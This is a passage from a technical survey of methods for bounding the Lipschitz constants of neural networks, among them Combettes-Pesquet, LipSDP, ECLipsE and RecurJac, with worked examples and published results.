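If no weight is negative, K is easy to compute because it equals ‖W_m ... W_1‖. Each entry of W_m D_(m−1) ... D_1 W_1 is a sum over the paths from one input to one output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and gates. With nonnegative weights, paths cannot cancel, so closing a gate cannot increase any entry. Reducing an entry of a nonnegative matrix cannot increase its norm, so the maximum occurs with every gate open.

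For ReLU networks this norm is also the true constant L. When all the inputs are large and positive, every neuron that the inputs can influence is active, and the network's Jacobian is W_m ... W_1. The alternating network has no negative weights, so its exact constant is 1 at any even depth.

Combettes and Pesquet prove the formula for K under a weaker condition. For each output, the products of the weights along every path must all have the same sign, apart from any that are zero. The identity network meets this condition, since its two paths have products 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1). The formula correctly gives K = 2, although L is only 1. Without a sign condition, K is at most the norm of the product after replacing every weight by its absolute value.

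The result can fail if the activation mixes coordinates. Combettes and Pesquet give a two-layer example in which W_1 has rows (1, 3) and (3, 3), and W_2 has rows (10, 2) and (7, 4). The activation, which is still ½-averaged, applies a reflection U, then tanh to each coordinate, then U again. The norm of W_2 W_1 is 54.72, but a small change to the input (−3.4, 2) can change the output by 58.18 times as much.

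We can see why by absorbing the reflections into the weights, which gives an ordinary tanh network with matrices U W_1 and W_2 U. Because U W_1 has negative entries, the paths through the second hidden neuron partly cancel those through the first, so closing the second gate makes the network steeper. With that gate closed and the first one open, the norm is 59.54. Some inputs come arbitrarily close to these gate values, so 59.54 is the true Lipschitz constant. The Combettes-Pesquet bound is 60.50, and P is 66.29.

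### Other activations and trained networks

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, developed a method called LipLT for activations with slopes between any two numbers α and β. It separates off a linear part with the midpoint slope (α + β)/2. The remainder has Lipschitz constant (β − α)/2. For two layers the bound is

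½(α + β) ‖W_2 W_1‖ + ½(β − α) ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖.

For a plain chain of ReLU layers, LipLT's recursion is the same as Combettes and Pesquet's. For other activations, it can use the actual range of slopes. The sigmoid's slopes lie between 0 and 1/4, so both coefficients are 1/8 instead of 1/2. GELU's slopes run from about −0.13 to 1.13, which gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.63.

For two layers without a skip connection, the midpoint is the best slope to separate off. Raising the slope towards the midpoint reduces the coefficient of ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ and increases that of ‖W_2 W_1‖ by the same amount, which never loosens the bound because ‖W_2 W_1‖ is never larger than ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖. Raising it past the midpoint increases both coefficients.

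LipLT needs about m²/2 norms, but Fazlyab and colleagues compute many of them in parallel on a graphics processor, so the running time grows only in proportion to depth. For the convolutional image classifiers they trained using the bound, P was 6.6 times the LipLT bound on MNIST, 6.0 times on CIFAR-10 and 34 times on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. These networks had 7, 8 and 10 layers of weights respectively, so LipLT tightened the bound by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 per activation.

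These ratios may not hold for ordinary networks, because the training method rewarded small LipLT values. The implementation also uses power iteration, so the reported values could be slightly too low.

### Max-pooling

Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. Combettes and Pesquet treat max-pooling as an operation with a = 1, so the chain is always cut there. Pintore and Després instead separate off a linear part. For two numbers,

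max(x, y) = ½(x + y) + ½|x − y|.

For a larger window, they take half the sum of all the values, plus half the difference between the largest value and the sum of the others. They tested this on three small MNIST classifiers with two convolutional and two dense layers. In the 1-norm, which sums the absolute values of the coordinates, the bound fell from 2,172 to 406, from 8,916 to 1,759 and from 13,480 to 2,488, a factor of at least 5 each time. With strong weight regularization, it fell by a factor of only about 3.

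In the ∞-norm, separating off a linear part can make the bound worse. Max-pooling has Lipschitz constant 1 in this norm, but the decomposition gives a 2 × 2 window a factor of 4. The second network has two max-pooling layers, with a reported layer product of 392,500 and a refined bound of 64,210. Using the correct constant of 1 for max-pooling would divide the layer product by at least 16, to about 24,500 or less, making it tighter than the refined bound.

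### Rescaling the hidden neurons

A different extension changes how we measure the hidden layers. Let S be a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Diagonal matrices can be multiplied in any order, so

W_2 D_1 W_1 = (W_2 S^(−1)) D_1 (S W_1).

Replacing W_1 by S W_1 and W_2 by W_2 S^(−1) therefore leaves K unchanged but can reduce P and the Combettes-Pesquet bound. In the two-layer alternating network, S = diag(1/2, 2) turns both matrices into the identity, which makes both bounds exact.

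Fazlyab and colleagues describe a related refinement for Euclidean length, though they did not use it in their experiments. For two ReLU layers, the refinement replaces the term ½‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ with ½‖T^(1/2) W_1‖, where T is a diagonal matrix such that T − W_2ᵀW_2 has no negative eigenvalues. Setting each diagonal entry of T to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of W_2ᵀW_2 always works. For the alternating network, this gives T = diag(1/4, 4) and a bound of ½ + ½ = 1.

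In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) combine averaged operators with weighted 1-norms. They report that this gives much tighter bounds without making verification less efficient.

They use the bound to prove that a system controlled by a neural network will probably reach its goal without entering an unsafe state. The proof checks a condition at a grid of points and uses a Lipschitz bound to extend it to the states in between, so a smaller bound allows a coarser grid. The smaller bound, together with a change to the condition that also lowers the constants involved, let them verify success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

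## Can matrix-inequality certificates tighten the bound at scale?

LipSDP bounds a whole network's Lipschitz constant with a single semidefinite program. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Its bound is never looser than the layer product P, but solving the program takes too much computation for large networks, so researchers have since looked for ways to get nearly the same bound with less computation.

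### One multiplier per neuron

Take any two inputs and follow the difference between them through the network. Let x_0 be the difference between the inputs, and let x_i be the difference after the i-th activation step. If a ReLU receives a difference u, it passes on a difference z that lies between 0 and u, so

z(u − z) ≥ 0.

An activation is slope-restricted if its slope stays between fixed limits α and β. For these activations, the inequality becomes (z − αu)(βu − z) ≥ 0. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives similar inequalities for other kinds of activation.

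LipSDP extends the earlier certificate for a single SeqLip factor to all the layers at once. It multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative number and adds up the results. Let Λ_i be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers for layer i. Suppose that, for some γ > 0,

‖x_0‖² − ‖W_m x_(m−1)‖²/γ − 2 Σ x_iᵀ Λ_i (W_i x_(i−1) − x_i) ≥ 0

for all vectors x_0, ..., x_(m−1), where the sum runs over the m − 1 activation steps. For differences that the network really produces, the sum is never negative, so ‖W_m x_(m−1)‖² ≤ γ‖x_0‖² and L ≤ √γ.

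As before, the condition requires a symmetric matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, but the matrix now covers the whole network. Its entries are linear in the multipliers and 1/γ, so a semidefinite solver can find the smallest γ that meets the condition.

P corresponds to one particular choice of multipliers, as Syed and Hu point out. Set γ = P² and let Λ_i be the identity divided by the squared product of the first i layer norms. Since

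2 x_iᵀ W_i x_(i−1) ≤ ‖x_i‖² + ‖W_i‖² ‖x_(i−1)‖²,

the terms from neighbouring layers cancel and the total is never negative. The best multipliers can only do better, so LipSDP's bound is at most P. It is also at least K, because the argument holds for any gates between 0 and 1, whether or not an input produces them. On the identity network it therefore gives 2, although the true constant is 1.

On classifiers with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, LipSDP gave smaller bounds than both SeqLip and the Combettes-Pesquet bound. Its bounds were close to the norm of W_m ... W_1, which is a lower bound on K, not on L. The experiment therefore shows only that LipSDP came close to K, although Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that it almost matched the true constant, L.

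### The variant that couples neurons is invalid

The 2019 paper proposes three variants. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that LipSDP-Network can return a number far below the true constant.

The pairwise multipliers assume that the difference between two neurons obeys the same inequality as a single neuron:

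(z_1 − z_2)((u_1 − u_2) − (z_1 − z_2)) ≥ 0.

Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. Then u_1 = 1.5 and u_2 = 1, while z_1 = 0 and z_2 = 1. The left-hand side is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5, so the inequality is false. The proof wrongly treats the two neurons as responding to a change in the same way, even though they start from different points on the ReLU's graph.

Pauli and colleagues also give a complete network for which the method fails. It computes tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which is close to a cosine between −π/2 and π/2 and has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.93. Both hidden neurons have input weight −1, so a change in x changes their inputs equally. The false inequality then implies that their outputs also change equally. Since the network's output depends only on the difference between those two outputs, LipSDP-Network certifies every positive constant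 as a Lipschitz bound.

LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid because they don't use the false inequality. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), three of whom also co-wrote the LipSDP paper, accept the counterexample in a footnote to *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*. In their experiments, coupling nearby neurons had lowered the estimate by at least a factor of ten, but those lower numbers are not proven bounds. A 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues still presents LipSDP with the multipliers from the disproved lemma. In the rest of this section, LipSDP without a suffix means LipSDP-Neuron.

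### Splitting the network into blocks

*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) estimates that the computation LipSDP needs for m layers of width n is proportional to m⁴n⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16. Fazlyab and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the network into blocks of consecutive layers, bounding each block separately and multiplying the bounds. With 5-layer blocks, they bounded a network of 500 hidden layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes, or 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Bounding a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, without splitting, also took about 12 minutes.

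The product of the block bounds is never tighter than LipSDP on the whole network, but how much looser it is depends on where the network is cut. In the four-layer alternating network, cutting after layer 2 doesn't loosen the bound, because the matrices in each half cancel and both halves have bound 1. Cutting after layers 1 and 3 separates matrices that would have cancelled, so the bound becomes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. With 20 layers, blocks of four still give the exact constant of 1, while blocks of five give 2⁴ = 16.

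A single cut can loosen the bound by an arbitrarily large factor. For diag(s, 1/s) followed by diag(1/s, s), LipSDP gives a bound of 1, but cutting between them gives s². Small increases also compound. The 500-layer network has about 99 cuts, so if each loosened the bound by 5%, the final bound would be about 125 times larger.

Xue and colleagues found a way to split LipSDP's computation without loosening the bound. The nonzero blocks in LipSDP's large matrix each involve either a single layer or two neighbouring layers. A theorem about such sparse matrices lets a solver replace the large constraint with several smaller ones, each covering a pair of neighbouring layers, without changing the optimum. On random networks with 10 to 50 neurons per layer, the resulting method, Chordal-LipSDP, was much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers. It was not necessarily faster for networks of 10 layers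 or fewer, because handling many small constraints also takes time.

### Passing a matrix from layer to layer

ECLipsE keeps more information than a block product by passing a matrix from each layer to the next. In Syed and Hu's scaling, it starts from M_1 = I and computes

M_(k+1) = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_k^(−1) W_kᵀ Λ_k.

The matrix M_(k+1) describes an ellipsoid that contains every difference the first k layers can produce from an input difference of length 1. In symbols,

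x_kᵀ M_(k+1) x_k ≤ ‖x_0‖².

For k = 1, this follows by minimizing ‖x_0‖² − 2x_1ᵀΛ_1(W_1 x_0 − x_1) over x_0. The minimum is at x_0 = W_1ᵀΛ_1 x_1 and equals x_1ᵀM_2 x_1. Later layers work the same way. The last matrix, W_m, then stretches the final ellipsoid, which gives

L ≤ √‖W_m M_m^(−1) W_mᵀ‖.

Xu and Sivaranjani proved that LipSDP's large inequality holds strictly if and only if every M_k has only positive eigenvalues and γ exceeds the squared bound above. Passing the matrices therefore does not itself loosen the bound. Any looseness relative to LipSDP comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time.

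ECLipsE chooses Λ_k by solving a small semidefinite program that minimizes the norm of W_(k+1) M_(k+1)^(−1) W_(k+1)ᵀ. This choice accounts for the directions that the next layer stretches most, but not for later layers. The amount of computation is proportional to mn⁴, so it grows linearly with the depth m.

ECLipsE-Fast needs no semidefinite program. It uses a single multiplier for each layer,

Λ_k = I / ‖W_k M_k^(−1) W_kᵀ‖,

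and its cost is proportional to mn³. The eigenvalues of M_(k+1) are then never below that multiplier. If we replaced M_(k+1) with the multiplier times the identity, the ellipsoid would become a ball, and doing this at every layer would give P. ECLipsE-Fast is therefore never looser than P. A block product makes the same replacement, but only at its cuts.

For wide square matrices with independent, mean-zero Gaussian entries, random matrix theory implies that keeping the ellipsoid lowers the ECLipsE-Fast bound by about 22% at each activation. Replacing the ellipsoid with a ball at a cut loses that reduction, so each cut should make the bound about 1.28 times larger.

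The recursion is also less sensitive than P to errors in the layer norms. Any multiplier between 0 and 2/‖W_k M_k^(−1) W_kᵀ‖ gives a valid bound. If power iteration slightly underestimates that norm at an inner layer, the multiplier is slightly larger than intended but still within this range. Ignoring rounding errors, only the final norm needs a guaranteed upper bound.

### The alternating network

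For two layers, W_1 = diag(2, 1/2) and W_2 = diag(1/2, 2). The norm of W_1W_1ᵀ is 4, so ECLipsE-Fast sets Λ_1 = I/4. Then

M_2 = I/2 − diag(4, 1/4)/16 = diag(1/4, 31/64),

and W_2 M_2^(−1) W_2ᵀ = diag(1, 256/31). The bound is √(256/31) = 2.87, compared with P = 4 and a true constant of 1.

With four layers, the next two multipliers are 31/256 and about 0.0569, and the bound is 6.11, compared with P = 16. The Combettes-Pesquet bound is tighter in both cases, at 2.5 and 4.75.

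Part of the excess comes from how ECLipsE-Fast sets its multiplier. In the two-layer network, it uses 1/4, but the best single multiplier is 8/17, which gives a bound of 2.125. Even a product of block bounds can then be tighter than ECLipsE-Fast. Cutting the four-layer network in the middle and applying LipSDP-Layer to each half gives 2.125² ≈ 4.52.

The rest of the excess comes from forcing both neurons to share a multiplier. With Λ_1 = diag(1/4, 4), the recursion gives

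M_2 = diag(1/2, 8) − diag(1/4, 4) = diag(1/4, 4),

so W_2 M_2^(−1) W_2ᵀ is the identity and the bound is exactly 1. LipSDP is therefore free of the Combettes-Pesquet bound's limit of a factor of 2 per activation.

### Closed-form multipliers for each neuron

Syed and Hu give several other formulas for Λ_k that need no solver. Write Γ_k for W_k M_k^(−1) W_kᵀ. Any diagonal Λ_k with positive entries is valid as long as Λ_k^(−1) − ½Γ_k has only positive eigenvalues, which leaves a lot of choice:

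- ECLipsE-SN sets Λ_k = cI/‖Γ_k‖ with c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast is the case c = 1.
- ECLipsE-GC sets each neuron's multiplier to c divided by the sum of the absolute values in its row of Γ_k, again with c between 0 and 2.
- ECLipsE-GCS does the same after rescaling the neurons, replacing Γ_k by Q^(−1)Γ_kQ. By default, the diagonal matrix Q contains the diagonal entries of Γ_k.
- ECLipsE-Shift sets Λ_k^(−1) = T + c‖½Γ_k − T‖I with c > 1, where T is normally half the diagonal of Γ_k.

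On the two-layer alternating network, Γ_1 = diag(4, 1/4). ECLipsE-GC with c = 1 therefore chooses diag(1/4, 4), the multipliers that give the exact bound. It also gives a bound of 1 at every greater even depth, because the ellipsoid becomes a unit ball again after each pair of layers. ECLipsE-Shift fails on this network with its usual T, because ½Γ_1 − T is zero and M_2 becomes the zero matrix.

ECLipsE-GC can also be looser than P. For example, let the rows of W_1 be three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, and let W_2 be the row (1, −1, 0)/√2. P is 1.225, but ECLipsE-GC with c = 1 gives 1.265, because every row sum is 2 while the norm of Γ_1 is 1.5. Syed and Hu recommend computing all the bounds for several values of c and keeping the smallest, which is valid because all the bounds are. Each extra bound takes about as much computation as running ECLipsE-Fast once.

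### Measured bounds and running times

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random ReLU networks with 4 inputs and 1 output, scaling each layer's norm to a random value between 0.4 and 1.8. They ran the tests on a laptop and stopped any method that took more than 15 minutes. The table shows the bounds for three of the networks, with running times in brackets.

| Layers × neurons per layer | P | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron |
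|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 4.14 | 3.78 (0.02 s) | 3.77 (34 s) | 3.41 (18 s) | 3.41 (89 s) |
| 50 × 40 | 260.8 | 191.7 (0.04 s) | 190.5 (216 s) | 137.4 (28 s) | 137.0 (499 s) |
| 100 × 100 | 95.3 | 74.6 (0.19 s) | none | 57.7 (189 s) | none |

Choosing multipliers layer by layer loosens the bound very little here. ECLipsE's bound was within about 1% of LipSDP-Neuron's wherever both finished, and ECLipsE-Fast's was similarly close to LipSDP-Layer's. Sharing one multiplier across a layer loosens the bound much more, raising it by 39% in the 50-layer network.

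On 100-layer networks with 80 to 160 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast was faster and gave tighter bounds than splitting the network into blocks and multiplying their LipSDP-Layer bounds, at every block size tested. ECLipsE-Fast can never be tighter than LipSDP-Layer applied to the whole network, so the splitting must have loosened the bound more than ECLipsE-Fast's simple choice of multipliers did.

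Width is harder to handle than depth. In 50-layer networks, ECLipsE did not finish within 30 minutes once the width reached 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds at width 1,000.

These random networks are probably a poor guide to how much the methods tighten the bound on other networks. For the network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast's bound is only 22% below P, but for wide layers with mean-zero Gaussian weights, the method should reduce the bound by about that much at every activation. The weights may have had a nonzero mean, which would align the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers and make P unusually tight. That would also explain why the relative improvement shrinks as the layers get wider. At 50 layers, ECLipsE's bound is 38% of P with 20 neurons per layer and 72% with 100.

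Syed and Hu used the same code to generate random networks. ECLipsE-GC did best on these networks, reducing the bound for the 100 × 100 network from 74.57 to 67.64, still well above ECLipsE's 57.73. Weights of mostly the same sign, if the networks had them, would favour ECLipsE-GC, because row sums would then be close to the norm.

The ranking was different on trained networks. For four three-layer MNIST classifiers with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Shift was the tightest closed-form method, with bounds from 17.3 to 19.0, 3% to 8% below those of ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE-GC was looser than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four. ECLipsE-SN did better with c = 1.3 than with c = 1 on the MNIST networks, but worse on the random ones.

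### Later extensions

The original ECLipsE assumes that the lowest slope of every activation is zero. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, remove this restriction and let each neuron have its own slope limits, so the new version can use the positive lowest slope of leaky ReLU. Its computational complexity is still linear in depth, and it has a closed-form variant. Narrower slope limits also give tighter bounds over a small region of inputs, which the next section covers. The 2025 paper describes LipSDP's computational complexity as exponential in depth, but Xu and Sivaranjani's earlier estimate of m⁴n⁴ is polynomial.

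Another approach keeps LipSDP's optimum but changes the solver. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes EP-LipSDP, which turns the constraint into an eigenvalue problem that gradient-based methods can solve with much less memory. However, the solver may not get near the optimum. In the 2024 ECLipsE tests, a method of this type called LipDiff returned a bound 2.6 million times larger than P for the network with 50 layers of 40 neurons. Such a result is useless, but it does no harm because P is always available as a valid bound.

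Wang and colleagues use these methods to analyse feedback systems that contain a neural network, such as a robot and its controller. The simplest stability test replaces the network with its Lipschitz bound, which leaves out which directions the network amplifies. Their method keeps this information by passing matrices through the layers, as ECLipsE does, then checking a condition whose size depends on the system and the widths of the network's last two layers, but not on its depth.

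## What if only activation patterns that can occur are counted?

SeqLip, the Combettes-Pesquet bound, LipSDP and ECLipsE cannot fall below the free-gate maximum K, even when K is far above the true constant. A bound below K has to rule out some activation patterns, usually by considering a limited region of inputs over which many gates cannot change.

### The identity network

The identity network replaces x with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is x again, k times in a row. No activation separates the last matrix of one copy from the first matrix of the next, so the two merge into a single matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose norm is 2. There are k − 1 of these merged matrices. The first and last matrices of the network each have norm √2, so

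P = √2 × 2^(k−1) × √2 = 2^k.

As shown earlier, a single copy has K = 2 but a true constant of 1, because its neurons receive x and −x and no input opens both gates. With k copies, opening every gate gives K = 2^k, but the true constant is still 1.

Any bound between K and P must also equal 2^k, including SeqLip, the Combettes-Pesquet bound, LipSDP and ECLipsE-Fast. These methods reduce the excess caused by misalignment between layers, but this network's layers are perfectly aligned.

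### Stable neurons

A neuron is stable over a region if its ReLU is on for every input in the region or off for every one. Interval arithmetic is a simple way to find stable neurons. It passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. To get an upper bound on a ReLU's input, one multiplies each positive weight by the upper end of its incoming range and each negative weight by the lower end, then adds up the products and the bias. If the result is zero or less, the neuron is off for every input in the region.

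A neuron that is off for every input in a convex region passes on no change there, so one can delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Multiplying the norms of the reduced matrices gives a local bound, which holds for any two inputs in the region. Huang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) that this bound never exceeds P, since deleting rows or columns cannot increase a matrix's spectral norm.

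For inputs in [1, 2], the first two neurons of the identity network receive numbers in [1, 2] and [−2, −1]. The second neuron is always off, so it can be deleted. The next copy then also receives inputs in [1, 2], and its second neuron can be deleted too. Every reduced matrix is the single number 1, so the bound is 1 for any k.

For inputs in [−1, 1], both neurons receive numbers in [−1, 1] and output numbers in [0, 1]. The next copy subtracts one output from the other, which gives [−1, 1] again. Interval arithmetic does not record that one of the two outputs is always zero, so it finds no stable neurons and the bound stays at 2^k. Shrinking the region to [−0.001, 0.001] does not help, because both neurons still switch on or off at 0.

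### Splitting the region

Suppose we split [−1, 1] at 0. The second neuron of every copy is always off on [0, 1], and the first is always off on [−1, 0], so each half has a bound of 1. The larger of the two bounds holds for the whole interval, because the path between two inputs in different halves can be split at 0, and the output changes over each part by at most that part's length.

The position of the split matters. Repeatedly halving [−1, 2] gives cuts at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, but never at 0, so the piece around 0 always keeps the bound 2^k. Splitting every input coordinate is also impractical for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and cutting each pixel's range once gives 2^784 pieces.

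An alternative is to split on whether a chosen neuron is on or off. This avoids splitting coordinates that have little effect, but the number of cases can still double with each unstable neuron.

### Local bounds for training

Huang and colleagues designed their reduced-norm bound for training, where it must be computed for every image. They made more neurons stable by replacing ReLU with a clipped version that stops increasing above a threshold. A neuron whose input stays above the threshold has a constant output, so they can delete it too. They learn a threshold for each neuron during training and can add a penalty that encourages more neurons to have constant outputs.

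Their worked example has W_1 = W_2 = diag(3, 2, 1), W_3 = (1, 1, 1) and thresholds of 1. The region is a ball of radius 0.1 around (1, −1, 0). The first neuron in each hidden layer stays above its threshold and the second stays off, so only the third can vary. The reduced norms are all 1, so the bound is 1, compared with P = 9√3, about 15.6. With ordinary ReLUs, one could delete only the second neurons, and the bound would be 9√2, about 12.7.

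For image classifiers, the reduction depends on how the network was trained. Huang and colleagues computed local bounds for CIFAR-10 classifiers over balls of radius 36/255, about 0.14. For an ordinarily trained network, the local bound was 4.81 × 10^8, about a third of the global product of 1.52 × 10^9. For a network trained to keep the global product small, the local bound was only 2% lower, at 11.08 compared with 11.35. A network trained with the local bound had a local bound of 6.68, 15% below its global product of 7.89.

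The network trained with the local bound had more varying neurons than the one trained with the global product, even though its local bound was tighter. Deleting a row reduces a norm substantially only if the row contributes to the direction that the matrix stretches most. Training with the local bound probably tended to switch off the neurons that mattered most for the norms. All these norms come from power iteration, so the computed values could be slightly too low.

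### Neurons that are always on

Deleting inactive neurons does not fix the looseness caused by misalignment. In a small region around (1, 1), every neuron in the m-layer alternating network stays on, so there is nothing to delete and the local bound is still 2^m. But the network is linear over this region, and multiplying its matrices together gives the exact constant, 1.

When only some neurons in a layer are always on, merging is harder. One can separate the paths through those neurons from the paths through unstable neurons and add the norms of the two parts, but this can make the bound worse. For example, suppose both matrices of a two-layer network are the 2 × 2 identity, with one neuron always on and the other unstable. Each part has norm 1, so the sum is 2, but P is 1. Huang and colleagues chose not to merge always-on neurons for this reason.

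### Bounding each entry of the Jacobian

Fast-Lip, introduced by Weng and colleagues in 2018, computes a range for every entry of a ReLU network's Jacobian, one layer at a time. With one hidden layer, each entry is a sum over the hidden neurons, where each term is a gate multiplied by two weights. Suppose the weight products are 3, −2 and 1, the first neuron is always on, and the other two are unstable. The entry then lies between 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 + 1 = 4.

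The ranges widen at each layer, and Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) report that Fast-Lip gives useful robustness results only for networks with fewer than four layers. Their method, RecurJac, uses the signs of the Jacobian entries it has already bounded. If the part of the Jacobian after a neuron is never negative, the gate value that maximizes the final entry depends only on the sign of the weight before the neuron. RecurJac can then fix that gate at its worst value, merge the weights on either side, and repeat the process on the shallower network that results. For a network with L layers, RecurJac takes at most L times as long as Fast-Lip, and its local bounds were up to 100 times smaller.

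RecurJac still uses plain intervals when a neuron is unstable and the sign of the later part is unknown. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) replace these intervals with sloping lines in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. Suppose the later part's entry, J, is between −1.5 and 1.5, and let d be the neuron's gate. The interval method only bounds Jd between −1.5 and 1.5. But Jd also lies between (J − 1.5)/2 and (J + 1.5)/2, which are only 1.5 apart for any given J. Because these limits depend on J, some of the uncertainty can cancel when the new method combines them with other terms. Shi and colleagues proved that no other pair of straight lines gives tighter limits.

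They compared the methods on image classifiers, measuring the size of a change by the largest change in any coordinate. The table gives local bounds averaged over 100 test images and computed without any splitting.

| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 dense layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
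| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.71 × 10^6 | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 3.65 × 10^8 | 1.25 × 10^7 | 1.05 × 10^6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.51 × 10^6 | 24,032 | 4,557 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 8.71 × 10^7 | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The improvement over the layer product is largest for the six-layer Tiny-ImageNet network, at a factor of about 3,500. Computing the bound for that network took 137 seconds per image. These ratios compare a local bound with a global one, so they partly reflect how much less steep a network can be near a test image than elsewhere. Shi and colleagues say that their method is still difficult to scale to networks with tens of convolutional layers.

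Splitting on unstable neurons, starting with those whose gates seem to add most to the bound, can tighten the bounds further. A minute of splitting reduced the average bound for the dense MNIST network from 688 to 397, but for the convolutional MNIST network only from 5,473 to 5,459.

They describe a split as fixing one neuron's gate and leaving the other neurons unchanged. If that is accurate, splitting cannot help on the identity network over [−1, 1], because one of the cases still has every gate open. To rule out that case, the method would have to use the fact that x > 0 switches off the second neuron. This may also explain why, on one network in their tests, the search finished in 14 seconds, well within its 60-second limit, but gave a bound of 15.82 when the exact constant was 15.71.

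### Matrix inequalities with local slopes

ECLipsE-Gen-Local adds local information to the matrices that ECLipsE passes from layer to layer. At layer i, Xu and Sivaranjani first bound how fast each neuron's input can change. If w is the neuron's row of W_i, and M is the matrix that layer i receives from the layer before it (the identity for the first layer), this rate is at most

√(w M^(−1) wᵀ).

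Multiplying the rate by the region's radius shows how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the centre. That range gives narrower limits on the slope of the neuron's activation, which the algorithm uses to compute the next matrix. Xu and Sivaranjani proved that narrower slope limits never loosen the bound when the multipliers are the best ones for the whole network.

This method can use always-on neurons as well as inactive ones. For an always-on ReLU, both slope limits are 1, and the inequality for a change u in its input and a change z in its output becomes −(z − u)² ≥ 0. This forces z = u, so the certificate treats the neuron as exactly linear if its multiplier is large enough. Very large multipliers cause numerical problems, so the algorithm limits them. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the algorithm merges the neighbouring weight matrices instead, which makes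 the bound exact for the alternating network near (1, 1).

The fastest variant, which uses a formula instead of a solver, loses some of this information. It replaces every positive lower limit on a slope with 0, so it treats an always-on ReLU as unstable unless every slope in the layer is fixed.

The paper gives the wrong slope limits for ELU, an activation equal to γ(e^x − 1) for negative x. Its slope there is γe^x, which is below γ, but the printed formula gives γ as the lower limit. With γ = 1, both limits are always 1, so the method would treat any ELU network as linear. For example, it would give a bound of 0 for ELU(x) − ELU(x − 1), whose slope just below x = 0 is about 0.63. The paper's general definition is correct, and the code may use that instead. But some of the most striking results are for ELU networks, including a bound more than 10^7 times smaller than the one LipSDP gives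 when the network is split into blocks. Those results are guaranteed only if the code used the correct limits.

### How the bound depends on the size of the region

As a region grows, more neurons become unstable. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on a three-layer ReLU network with 16 inputs and a width of 64. In the table, the radius is the largest allowed change in any coordinate. The exact values come from LipMIP, the mixed-integer method of Jordan and Dimakis, run with a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

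| Radius | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues, no splitting | Shi and colleagues, with splitting | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.02 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 33.02 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 | 15.71 |
| 0.1 | 33.02 | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 | unfinished |
| 0.2 | 33.02 | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 | unfinished |

At radius 0.01, all the local methods give the exact constant. At radius 0.2, RecurJac's bound is about twice the layer product P, even though P holds for every input. Methods that bound the Jacobian entry by entry don't account for which entries can be large together, and the resulting overestimate grows with the number of unstable neurons. A program should therefore compute P as well and keep the smaller number. The reduced-norm bound doesn't need this safeguard because it never exceeds P.

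Xu and Sivaranjani tested a wider range of radii, from 5 down to 1/3125, around a fixed input to a random 30-layer network with leaky ReLUs and 128 neurons per layer. The layer product was 3.07 × 10^10, while the norm of the Jacobian at the centre was only 0.0015. The bound from their most accurate variant dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and the bound from the intermediate variant did so at 1/125. At the smallest radii, both bounds came close to the Jacobian norm at the centre, which is a lower bound on the local constant, so they were nearly exact. The layer product was more than 10^13 times this norm, but it may be much closer to the network's global constant, because the network may be much steeper elsewhere.

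### When a local bound supports a global claim

A local bound is guaranteed only within its region. Even the largest local bound across all the test images may not hold globally, because the network may be steeper between the images.

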